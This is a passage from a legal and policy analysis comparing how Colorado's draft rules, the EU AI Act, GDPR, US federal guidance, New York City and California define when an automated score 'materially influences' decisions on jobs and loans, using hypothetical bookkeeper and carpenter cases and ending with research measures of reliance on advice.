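The standards differ in how an organisation can rebut this. Standard 1 calls for evidence that the output was de minimis or played no part in the decision. For example, it may help to show that the decision maker recorded her own judgement before the output became available, that she never looked at the output, or that she applied some other fixed rule that settled the matter, such as a minimum grade average that the organisation had documented and applied consistently.

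Standard 2 gives four examples, joined with "and": the decision maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, she had authority to decide on that basis, and she knew enough to understand what she was reading.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a bookkeeping job. Her CV shows eight years of experience, a warm reference, and two jobs that each lasted less than a year. The employer's system scores her 38 out of 100 and recommends rejection. The hiring manager sees the score and rejects her.

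The presumption applies under either standard because the score was about her, the manager reviewed it before deciding, and the decision matched it. The employer therefore has to show what happened.

If the manager read the CV and typed "too many short jobs" into the file before the system displayed the score, the employer should succeed under Standard 1, because this is that standard's first example of a rebuttal. The employer should also succeed under Standard 2, because the manager studied the CV and found a reason in it to say no.

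Now suppose the manager was about to offer an interview because of the reference, but then saw the 38, looked again at the two short jobs, and changed her mind. Under Standard 1, the score plainly counts, even if she spent ten minutes on the CV and two seconds on the score. Under Standard 2, the employer has a good case that it doesn't. The manager reviewed substantial information besides the score, the short jobs were consistent with a rejection, she had authority, and she knows what bookkeepers do. None of the four examples concerns whether she reached her view before she saw the score.

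The attorney general could reply that a score that reversed the decision must have been a substantial factor, whatever else the manager read. That is probably the better interpretation of Standard 2. But he would need to know that she had been about to offer the interview, which only she would know unless she had written it down.

If the manager looked at nothing except the score, the employer loses under both standards.

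The system might instead remove everyone below 50, so that the manager never sees the application. The presumption covers this, because the system used the score to screen what reached her. Standard 2 doesn't help the employer, since nobody reviewed anything about the applicant. Standard 1 is less clear, because its examples include evidence that the decision maker did not view the output. An employer could argue that the filter had no effect on the decision because the manager never saw the score. That argument ought to fail, because the score was part of the process that rejected the applicant and the statute lists "constraining" as a form of influence. A final rule could prevent the argument by limiting this kind of evidence to cases where a person considered the file.

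| What the hiring manager did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| recorded a rejection before seeing the score | Employer escapes | Employer probably escapes |
| changed her mind after seeing the score | Duties apply | Employer may escape |
| read only the score | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| read the file but never opened the score | No presumption | No presumption |
| never saw the file because the system removed it | Duties should apply, with some doubt | Duties apply |

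The presumption works less well when the output is a number. Suppose a manager plans to pay $60,000, the system suggests a salary of $40,000, and she settles on $50,000. The output has moved her halfway, but it isn't obvious that $40,000 is "consistent with" $50,000. The attorney general could still prove material influence under the statute, but might have to do so without the presumption.

### The October draft and its critics

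The department revised its proposals on 6 October 2026. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the interim draft adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption. The draft also accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebutting the presumption. This seems to combine the more lenient definition with one of the rebuttals from Standard 1.

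A score's influence depends largely on what the organisation applies the cut-off to. The score has little influence if every bookkeeper must hold a certain qualification, but it is decisive if nobody scoring below 50 gets an interview. The August text covered only dispositive factors other than the output, which would exclude the interview rule, and the final version should keep that limit.

Business groups had pressed for Standard 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued in September that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a person reviewed and agreed with. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from an association of technology companies, objected in July that the statute's own threshold was far lower than California's, which requires the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. SIFMA (2026), which represents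 securities firms, wanted a stronger version of Standard 2 and asked the department to recognise that software that only sorts cases for human review does not materially influence a decision.

SIFMA's request is reasonable if the reviewer assesses the application afresh. If the system approves easy applications and sends the rest, including the carpenter's, to an officer, he at least gets a person's attention. But if the officer knows that she sees only the doubtful cases, she has already learned from the system that his is doubtful. A blanket exclusion would therefore be too broad. Whether the system materially influenced her decision should depend on what she knows about the sorting and what she does next.

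The Chamber still objects to the presumption, arguing that a rule based on whether the output matches the outcome confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained manager independently reached the same answer as the system. Because a more accurate system will agree with good managers more often, the Chamber says the rule "penalizes accuracy". The Chamber also argues that employers would have less reason to pay for human review, and that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, not just match it.

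The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. The carpenter's lender had identical records for an officer who followed the score and one who had already made up her mind. But the presumption also requires that the manager reviewed the output before or while deciding, or that the system used it for screening. The legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions, and an employer can rebut this one. In securities cases, courts likewise presume reliance from facts that investors can prove, and leave the company to show that a particular investor would have sold anyway. An employer is in a better position than the company to rebut the presumption, because it designs the screen, keeps the logs, and can have managers record a provisional view before the score appears.

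The Chamber's proposed replacement has the same weakness the Chamber sees in the presumption. Crenshaw would ask whether the decision maker had authority, understood the subject, reviewed relevant information independently and could reject the result. Authority and expertise make independence more likely, but they don't establish it. The manager who changed her mind about the bookkeeper had plenty of both. The Chamber would therefore replace one imperfect sign of the output's influence with several imperfect signs of the decision maker's independence, and the errors would harm the applicant.

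If the presumption applies to thousands of decisions in which the score made no difference, applicants will receive many notices with little useful information, and employers will have to consider requests for review from people the system didn't harm. A similar worry about trivial information led the Supreme Court to raise the materiality standard in *TSC*. But a notice costs much less than a securities lawsuit, so Colorado can tolerate more false positives.

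Consumer groups think the proposals are too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking the department to close loopholes in the statute. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The bookkeeper's case lends some support to this complaint. Standard 2 gives an employer a reason to have a qualified person read the file, which is worth encouraging. But it could also excuse the employer from telling the applicant about a score that kept her from getting an interview, and she would then lose her right to a human review as well.

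### When the Colorado duties begin

The attorney general must adopt rules on notices after adverse outcomes and on consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rules on material influence are optional, so the statute's two-part definition could apply without either standard. The act's effective-date clause does not make the start date conditional on the attorney general finishing his rules in time, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional.

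Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing complained about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, and the Chamber pointed out that this statement doesn't bind him. Until 2030, the act itself usually gives an organisation sixty days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

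Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026. The suit challenged the 2024 act, which Colorado has since replaced, and the new duties haven't started, so it's unclear how much the suspension would cover in January. Organisations would be unwise to rely on the suspension. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still described the beginning of 2027 as the real start of compliance.

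### The EU's exemption for systems that don't influence decisions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists sensitive uses in Annex III, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing creditworthiness. A system intended for a listed use normally counts as high-risk, and its provider (usually the company that develops it) must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight.

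Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that doesn't significantly endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance by "not materially influencing the outcome" of decisions. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Taken alone, this description is stricter than either Colorado standard, because an output that plays a small part in the substance of a decision could still have some impact on it.

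A system can qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption by meeting any one of four conditions. One covers systems that the provider intends for a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications or sorting incoming documents by type. Another covers systems that the provider intends to improve work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.

Another condition covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them. The recital's example is software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual marking pattern. The provider must not intend the system to replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review. A flag may well lead the teacher to change a mark, so the condition allows some influence if she decided first and then properly reconsiders.

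The remaining condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching or translating files that someone will assess later. It resembles Colorado's exclusion for tools that organise information and has the same weakness. If a search tool fails to find the carpenter's contract, that failure may decide his application even though the tool did only preparatory work.

These conditions depend on what task a system performs. A provider must show that its system performs one of a few types of task that the legislature considered unlikely to matter, and it must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. It doesn't have to estimate how often the system changes a decision.

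The Act then removes most scores about people from the exemption, because a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Systems that score the bookkeeper's suitability for a job or predict whether the carpenter will repay both do this. Their providers can't use the exemption by arguing that a manager or loan officer gives the score little weight. So although the Act uses the words "materially influencing", it will seldom require anyone to examine how much a score about a person influenced a particular decision.

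### What the Commission's draft guidelines add

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Section 2.7, which covers the exemption, confirms that classification follows a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can't avoid the high-risk rules by pointing to a customer who ignores the rankings.

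The draft also states that adding a human doesn't by itself exempt a system from the high-risk class. This must be right, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight were enough for an exemption, a provider that complied with this requirement would no longer be subject to it. This is stricter than Colorado's Standard 2, under which an output can fall below the threshold if a qualified person reads the rest of the file.

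Finally, the Commission would judge linked systems together. An employer might buy one program to extract dates and job titles from CVs, another to turn them into scores and a third to rank the applications. The first might look like a narrow procedural task on its own, but it is part of a system for evaluating applicants when considered with the others. Without such a rule, a provider could split a high-risk product into several parts that each seem low-risk.

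These guidelines are a draft, and even final Commission guidelines don't bind the courts. But the first two points follow closely from the Act, so they are likely to hold. The treatment of linked systems is more open to dispute, for example when one customer happens to connect a general-purpose document reader to a scoring tool.

### Intended purpose and actual use

The EU's test can be applied before sale, using documents the provider writes. Nobody has to reconstruct what a manager was thinking, and the answer is the same for every applicant. The requirements it brings, such as testing and documentation, have to be in place before the product reaches a customer, so a test of actual influence would come too late.

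The drawback is that the EU test doesn't depend on how people actually use a system's output. The system that scored the carpenter is still high-risk even if no officer ever opens the score. Conversely, a manager might paste the bookkeeper's CV into a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether to interview her, a use the chatbot's provider may never have intended. The AI Act partly deals with this by treating a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider, with a provider's duties. But a regulator would first have to find out what the manager was doing, and the chatbot's sales material wouldn't show it.

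Colorado's test suits duties owed to one person after one decision. The bookkeeper needs to know whether the employer's software played a part in her rejection more than she needs to know its general purpose. Only evidence of actual use can show that, and the employer holds it. The act requires organisations to keep compliance records for at least three years, but it doesn't expressly require a log of when each manager opened each score. Without such a log, both sides may have to argue from the presumption alone.

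The two laws' approaches overlap. Colorado also uses intended purpose for developers, who must give their customers documentation only if they marketed, configured or sold a system to materially influence important decisions. And the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so whether the right applies depends on what happened in the individual case.

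## What other thresholds do laws on automated decisions use?

Most laws on automated decisions don't use the phrase "material influence". Some apply if an output formed any part of the basis for a decision, while others apply only if no person was properly involved. Five of these laws can be roughly ranked by the role an output must play: part of the basis, a principal basis, the factor given the most weight, a determining role, and a replacement for human judgement. The ranking is rough because courts and regulators haven't always given the words their most obvious meaning.

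### "In whole or in part"

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a business to notify a person if it refuses them credit or charges them more for insurance based "in whole or in part" on information in a consumer report. A consumer report is, roughly, information about someone's creditworthiness from an agency that collects it. The notice explains how to reach the agency, get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The carpenter's lender would have to send him this notice only if its system had used data from such an agency.

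In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court of the United States raised the threshold set by the words "in part", which looks like about the lowest a legislature could write. GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, sold car insurance at lower rates to customers it considered less risky. When Ajene Edo applied, GEICO obtained his credit score and offered him a standard policy rather than a cheaper one. It sent him no notice, because he would have received the same offer with a "neutral" score, calculated without his credit history. Edo sued, and the court of appeals sided with him because a better credit score would have got him a cheaper policy.

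The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that "based on" ordinarily indicates a but-for cause, so an insurer must give notice only if the credit report was a necessary condition of the higher price. On this reading, "in part" covers cases where the report is one of several necessary causes. For example, a driver might pay more because of a speeding conviction and a poor credit report together, when neither alone would have raised the price.

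The Court accepted that the words could also cover every case in which an insurer merely considered the report, but it chose the narrower reading because a customer has little practical reason to worry about a report that made no difference. It gave the example of a driver whose record is so bad that every insurer would charge the highest rate, whatever the credit report contained.

A but-for test also needs a baseline price to compare with the actual one. The government, supporting the customers, proposed the price that the customer would have paid with the best possible credit score. The Court instead chose the price that the customer would have paid if the insurer had not considered the score. Suppose a driver would pay $1,000 without a credit score and $800 with a perfect one. If her actual score raises the price to $1,100, she gets a notice under either baseline. If it lowers the price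 to $900, she gets a notice only under the government's baseline.

Now suppose her true record would have earned her a price of $850, but the credit agency has confused her with a cousin who doesn't pay his bills, and the insurer charges her $1,000. The error costs her $150, but she receives no notice, because $1,000 is also the neutral price. The Court admitted that its approach would leave some people in this position, but thought it would be worse to require a notice for everyone who didn't get the best rate. Presumably only a minority of customers get that rate, so insurers would have to send "slews" of notices, which would "go the way of junk mail".

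This is the same worry about trivial information as in *TSC*, and the Court had no figures for how often either problem would occur. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg didn't join the parts of the opinion on causation and the comparison price. The majority's rule is easier to defend because customers can sue over a missing notice. They can recover their actual losses if the business was negligent. If it knowingly or recklessly broke the law, they can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, plus possible punitive damages.

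GEICO could apply this test exactly because it set prices with a formula, which it could run twice. A lender could recalculate the carpenter's score without the credit agency's data, but it would still have to guess what the loan officer would have done with the new score.

Laws also differ in what the factor must cause. A different statute requires US federal agencies to make personnel decisions free from any discrimination based on age. In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court repeated what it had said about "based on" in *Safeco*, but held that age need not be a but-for cause of the employment decision. An agency breaks the law if age caused it to treat someone differently in the process of making that decision. A legislature could similarly require a notice when an AI score changed how an officer handled an application, even if she would have denied it anyway.

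### "A principal basis"

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget set the rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit and jobs.

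The memorandum's definitions don't explain the phrase "a principal basis", but the "a" suggests that one decision can have several. If an official decides a disability claim by giving about equal attention to a doctor's report and a system's estimate of how long the claimant will be unable to work, both are principal bases. A program that checks the claimant's postcode is not one, even if a wrong postcode would have delayed the claim.

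Under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having an official sign each decision. The classification depends on how much the official relies on the output. According to a footnote, an agency may use AI somewhere in a sensitive process without that use being high-impact, if the output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

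The agency makes this judgement itself. The memorandum lists categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. If an official thinks a use in one of those categories falls below the threshold, the official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can later overrule the decision. Agencies must also publish a summary of each of these decisions, as far as the law allows, and most must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

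This resembles the rebuttable presumption in Colorado's draft rules, except that the organisation rebutting the presumption also decides whether it has succeeded. If an agency finds that a use is high-impact, it must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer human review and appeals. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to put these practices in place, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. These requirements don't apply if an official concludes that the use isn't high-impact because staff treat the score as "just one input".

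A use above the threshold may still avoid some of the duties. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to Vought's office within 30 days. The memorandum gives members of the public no rights, so a rejected claimant couldn't sue an agency for misjudging what counts as a principal basis.

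OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, applies the same standard to recruitment. An agency would have to ask whether its managers normally choose from the system's ranking or form their own view of the candidates. The memorandum classifies uses of AI rather than single decisions, so a manager who ignores the ranking once doesn't take the system below the threshold.

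### "Substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, "substantially assist" would include most scores that a hiring manager takes seriously.

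The city's rules make the phrase much narrower. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The first and last conditions are fairly clear, but the second is harder to define because a criterion's stated weight can differ a lot from its effect.

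Suppose an employer rates applicants for the bookkeeping job out of 100 on an interview, a reference and a system's score, weighted at 40%, 30% and 30%. Interviewers are polite and rate everyone between 70 and 80, so the interview can make a difference of at most 0.40 × 10 = 4 points to an applicant's total. References are nearly always warm, so they do little to separate applicants. The system's scores run from 20 to 90, so they can make a difference of 0.30 × 70 = 21 points. The system will largely determine who gets the job, yet it seems to fall outside the law because the interview has more weight.

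*Null Compliance* (2024) makes the related criticism that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties because one gives the output more weight. Neither an applicant nor a researcher can tell which employer they are dealing with. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires, roughly five months after it took effect in July 2023. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

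The study doesn't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, or obtained an audit and chosen not to publish it. The study coins the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is ignoring the law or exempt from it.

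Employers have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares groups' success rates. If 30% of men and 27% of women reach the interview stage, the ratio for women is 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The tools might have been fair, but employers with lower ratios also had more reason to keep them private.

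Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is a small number for a city with so many employers, though it isn't directly comparable with the 18 from the earlier study, which checked a limited group of employers.

Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that when auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

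A better definition wouldn't have sent those calls to the right office, so the threshold isn't the only reason for the low number of audits. But the comptroller's comparison covered companies that had published an audit, so it provides little evidence about employers that had decided they didn't need one. Checking those employers requires finding out how managers use the scores. The department has agreed to conduct interviews and watch demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which might help.

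### "Solely", and a score that counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) appears to set a much higher threshold. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, this wouldn't help the carpenter if an officer had signed his denial after seeing his file.

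The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) avoided that result for some credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but said the details were a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

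Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which was plainly automated. The calculation also had a significant effect, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was too low. The Court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so that it plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit.

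This reasoning applies the word "solely" to an earlier decision, SCHUFA's calculation of the score, which nobody at the bank took part in. The final decision by someone at the bank matters only for determining whether the score had a significant effect.

The Court had a strong practical argument for this. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information about its logic that is required for Article 22 decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have that information, so OQ might not get it from either company. Under the Court's reading, SCHUFA may produce such a score only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. The person must also have safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision.

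The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's factual finding about what banks do. A different finding could change the result. If a bank received 200 applications with low scores and refused 196 of them (98%), that would look like "almost all cases". If it refused 120 (60%), the score might still have been the reason for most of those refusals, but it would be much harder to call the score decisive.

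Even a 98% agreement rate isn't conclusive, because it doesn't show causation. The German court had found that a low score *led to* refusal. Another court would need evidence of that, such as the bank's lending policy or testimony from its staff.

SCHUFA's duties also depend on how its customers use its scores. If one bank treats a low score as final and another carefully reviews every application, the same calculation is an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. New York employers can know which rules apply to them because they choose how much weight to give a tool, whereas a scoring company would have to find out from its customers.

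It is less clear how far the judgment applies when a lender calculates its own scores, as the carpenter's lender does. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that the applicant could fall into a gap between the other two. That gap doesn't exist when one company both calculates the score and makes the final decision. But the Court's broad definition of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of companies, so a lender would take a risk by assuming that an officer's signature is enough.

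In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to clarify that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. The proposed text keeps the word "solely" and does not define human involvement, so it would leave the argument over how strongly a lender must draw on a score mostly unresolved.

### "Without human involvement"

California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's consumer privacy law. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Zweifel-Keegan explains that "substantially replace" means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has a definition with three parts, and a reviewer must meet them all:

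- she knows how to interpret and use the output;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- she has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any part is missing, the technology has substantially replaced a person, even if someone signed the decision. A new employee who doesn't know what a score of 41 means fails the first part. An officer who needs a manager's permission every time they depart from the score probably fails the last. In that respect the rules are stricter than a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR.

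California's test doesn't measure how much the output influenced the decision. A trained officer with real authority who reads the whole file can count as human involvement even if she follows the score against her own inclination. This makes California's threshold the hardest of the five for an output to meet in an organisation with competent staff. M-25-21 could cover the same officer's decision, because human oversight doesn't exempt a use whose output is a principal basis for the decision.

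A business can prove two of the three parts from its training records and written policies. It is harder to prove that the reviewer analysed the other relevant information, which is the part she is most likely to miss when she is busy. An officer who opens the carpenter's bank statements for four seconds has looked at them but probably hasn't analysed them.

The rules cover a business only if its yearly revenue is above roughly $28 million, it processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A business that meets none of these conditions is exempt whatever its staff do. Colorado's law has no such exemption.

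A covered business must give people a notice before it uses the technology, describing the output, how the business will use it and what part a person will play. People can later ask for the output and an explanation of how the business used it. The business must also let them either opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards to someone who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for certain tools that assess whether an applicant can do a job.

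A business can therefore avoid the rules by having a person review every application before the decision, but not by having someone review only the appeals afterwards. If a lender receives 1,000 applications, reviewing them all properly at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If the system decides alone and rejects 400 people, 20 of whom appeal, reviewing the appeals at half an hour each takes ten hours. Real human involvement costs much more than complying with the rules. This favours the test, because few lenders would pay for full review just to avoid sending notices. But the cheapest option is to claim that officers reviewed every file when they only glanced at them, so an investigator would need to look for that.

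### Thresholds in medicine, Britain and Australia

US medical device law exempts some software that advises health professionals. British data law and Australian privacy law have their own tests for decisions that software makes or helps to make.

| Law | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on clinical decision support | Whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it | Software that fails this test, or the rule's other conditions, can be regulated as a medical device |
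| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | If not, and the decision is significant, the person can obtain human intervention and contest it |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Whether a program made the decision, or did something substantially and directly related to making it | If the decision could significantly affect someone, the organisation must describe such uses of personal information in its privacy policy |

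The American medical rule is unusual because it depends on whether the doctor can check the software's recommendation, not on whether she does. A maker can design for that and document it before selling the software, but a busy doctor may never open the explanation. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But a single recommendation is probably easier to follow without thinking than a list.

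Britain's test is close to California's, but the Act doesn't break "meaningful" down into parts, though it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling the person. Australia's threshold is much easier to meet, and most scores on a loan officer's screen would probably be "substantially and directly related" to her decision. The duty is correspondingly light, because it requires only a general statement in a privacy policy, which won't tell the carpenter whether a score affected his own application.

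### The loan officer under the five tests

None of the five main laws would cover every version of the carpenter's case. New York's applies only to employment, for example, and M-25-21 only to federal agencies. But we can still apply each law's test of influence to the lender as if the rest of the law fitted. Some of the tests concern an organisation's usual practice, so we assume that each version describes how the lender's officers normally work. We also assume that the score comes from a credit agency, as in *Safeco* and the SCHUFA case.

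| The officer | Fair Credit Reporting Act | M-25-21 | New York City | GDPR after SCHUFA | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never opened the score | No | No | No | No | No |
| had already decided | No | No | No | No | No |
| stopped reading at the score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| changed her mind | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if low scores nearly always prevail | No |
| saw only the files the system let through | Yes, if she would have approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

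None of the tests covers the officer who never opened the score or the one who had already decided before seeing it. The second case may be hard for a lender to prove, because it would need some record of when the officer decided.

The denial by the officer who stopped reading at the score meets every test except the one with the least demanding wording. She relied on nothing else, so the score was her principal basis, her only criterion and the determining factor, and she didn't analyse the other relevant information. But she would have denied the loan anyway if she had read the bank statements, so under *Safeco* the score wasn't a necessary condition of the denial, and the lender owes the carpenter no notice. It would owe notice to another applicant whose statements would have persuaded her to approve. Since nobody read either set of statements, the lender can't tell which applicant is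 owed notice, and its only safe course is to notify both.

For the officer who changed her mind, by contrast, the score was a but-for cause of the denial. New York's rules describe her case almost exactly, because she used an output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Her case probably meets the threshold in M-25-21 too, though an agency could argue that the bank statements remained the principal basis and the score only settled a close decision. That argument is weak if the statements had led her toward approval.

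Under California's test, the score doesn't count at all, because the loan officer understood it, studied the file and had authority to decide either way. The carpenter who lost his loan because of the score would therefore get no notice and no right of appeal. The carpenter who would have lost his loan anyway, but whose officer didn't read his statements, would get a notice and a chance to opt out or appeal. California's rules protect people from decisions that no competent person considered, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from finding the decisions that a score changed.

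## How can one tell whether advice changed a decision?

To apply any of these tests to a real lender, a regulator would have to find out what its officers did with the scores. Nobody can watch an officer decide the same application once with the score and once without it, with no memory of the first decision. Researchers approximate that comparison by comparing a person's judgement before and after the advice, or by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't.

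### How far an estimate moves

When the judgement and the advice are both numbers, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A loan officer might estimate an applicant's chance of default at 40%, see the system's estimate of 60%, and raise hers to 50%. Her weight of advice is then (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she kept her original estimate, and 1 means she adopted the system's.

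*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people weight each estimate by how precise they think it is, a person who gives advice a weight of w treats it as w ÷ (1 − w) times as precise as her own estimate. At a weight of 0.5 she considers the two equally precise, and at 0.8 she considers the advice four times as precise.

The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the officer starts at 58%, the system suggests 60%, and she ends at 63% because she noticed a missed payment on rereading the file, her weight of advice is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. If she ends at 55%, it is −1.5. Some researchers change values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, as *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) does. This keeps a few extreme values from distorting the average, but it also hides evidence that something other than the advice changed her estimate.

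Weight of advice also doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision, since a small move can reverse a decision that a larger move in another case would leave unchanged. For example, a lender might deny anyone with a default risk above 45%. An officer who first estimates 44%, then sees advice of 60% and moves to 46%, has a weight of only 0.125, but the applicant is now denied the loan.

### Counting changed minds

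For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches by the number of cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice. If an officer first disagrees with the system on 20 of 100 files and switches on 10 of those 20, her switch rate is 50%. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes the measure as the share of all decisions that people change, which would make her rate 10%. Anyone who quotes a switch rate should say which denominator it uses.

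On the first definition, the switch rate leaves out every case in which the person already agreed with the system. There is some reason for this, since in a small pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed a decision after receiving advice that matched it, and the researchers stopped showing such advice. But matching advice can still affect what someone does next. For example, an officer who leans slightly towards denial might have phoned the carpenter's client to ask about his contract, but decides not to after the system recommends denial. Her first and final decisions are the same, so the switch rate excludes her case, although the carpenter may have been denied the loan because of the advice.

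### Following good advice and bad advice

Weight of advice and the switch rate describe how much people rely on a system. Whether they rely on it when they should is harder to measure, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and many now report it as two ratios:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched;
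- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose an officer disagrees with the system on 100 files. The system is right on 60 of them, and she switches to its answer on 45 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She is right on the other 40 but keeps her answer on only 10, so her relative self-reliance is 25%. She follows the advice three times out of four whether it is right or wrong. A colleague with the same 100 disagreements switches on 57 of the 60 and 18 of the 40. His overall switch rate is also 75%, but his relative AI reliance is 95% and his relative self-reliance is 55%. He makes 79 correct decisions, compared with her 55.

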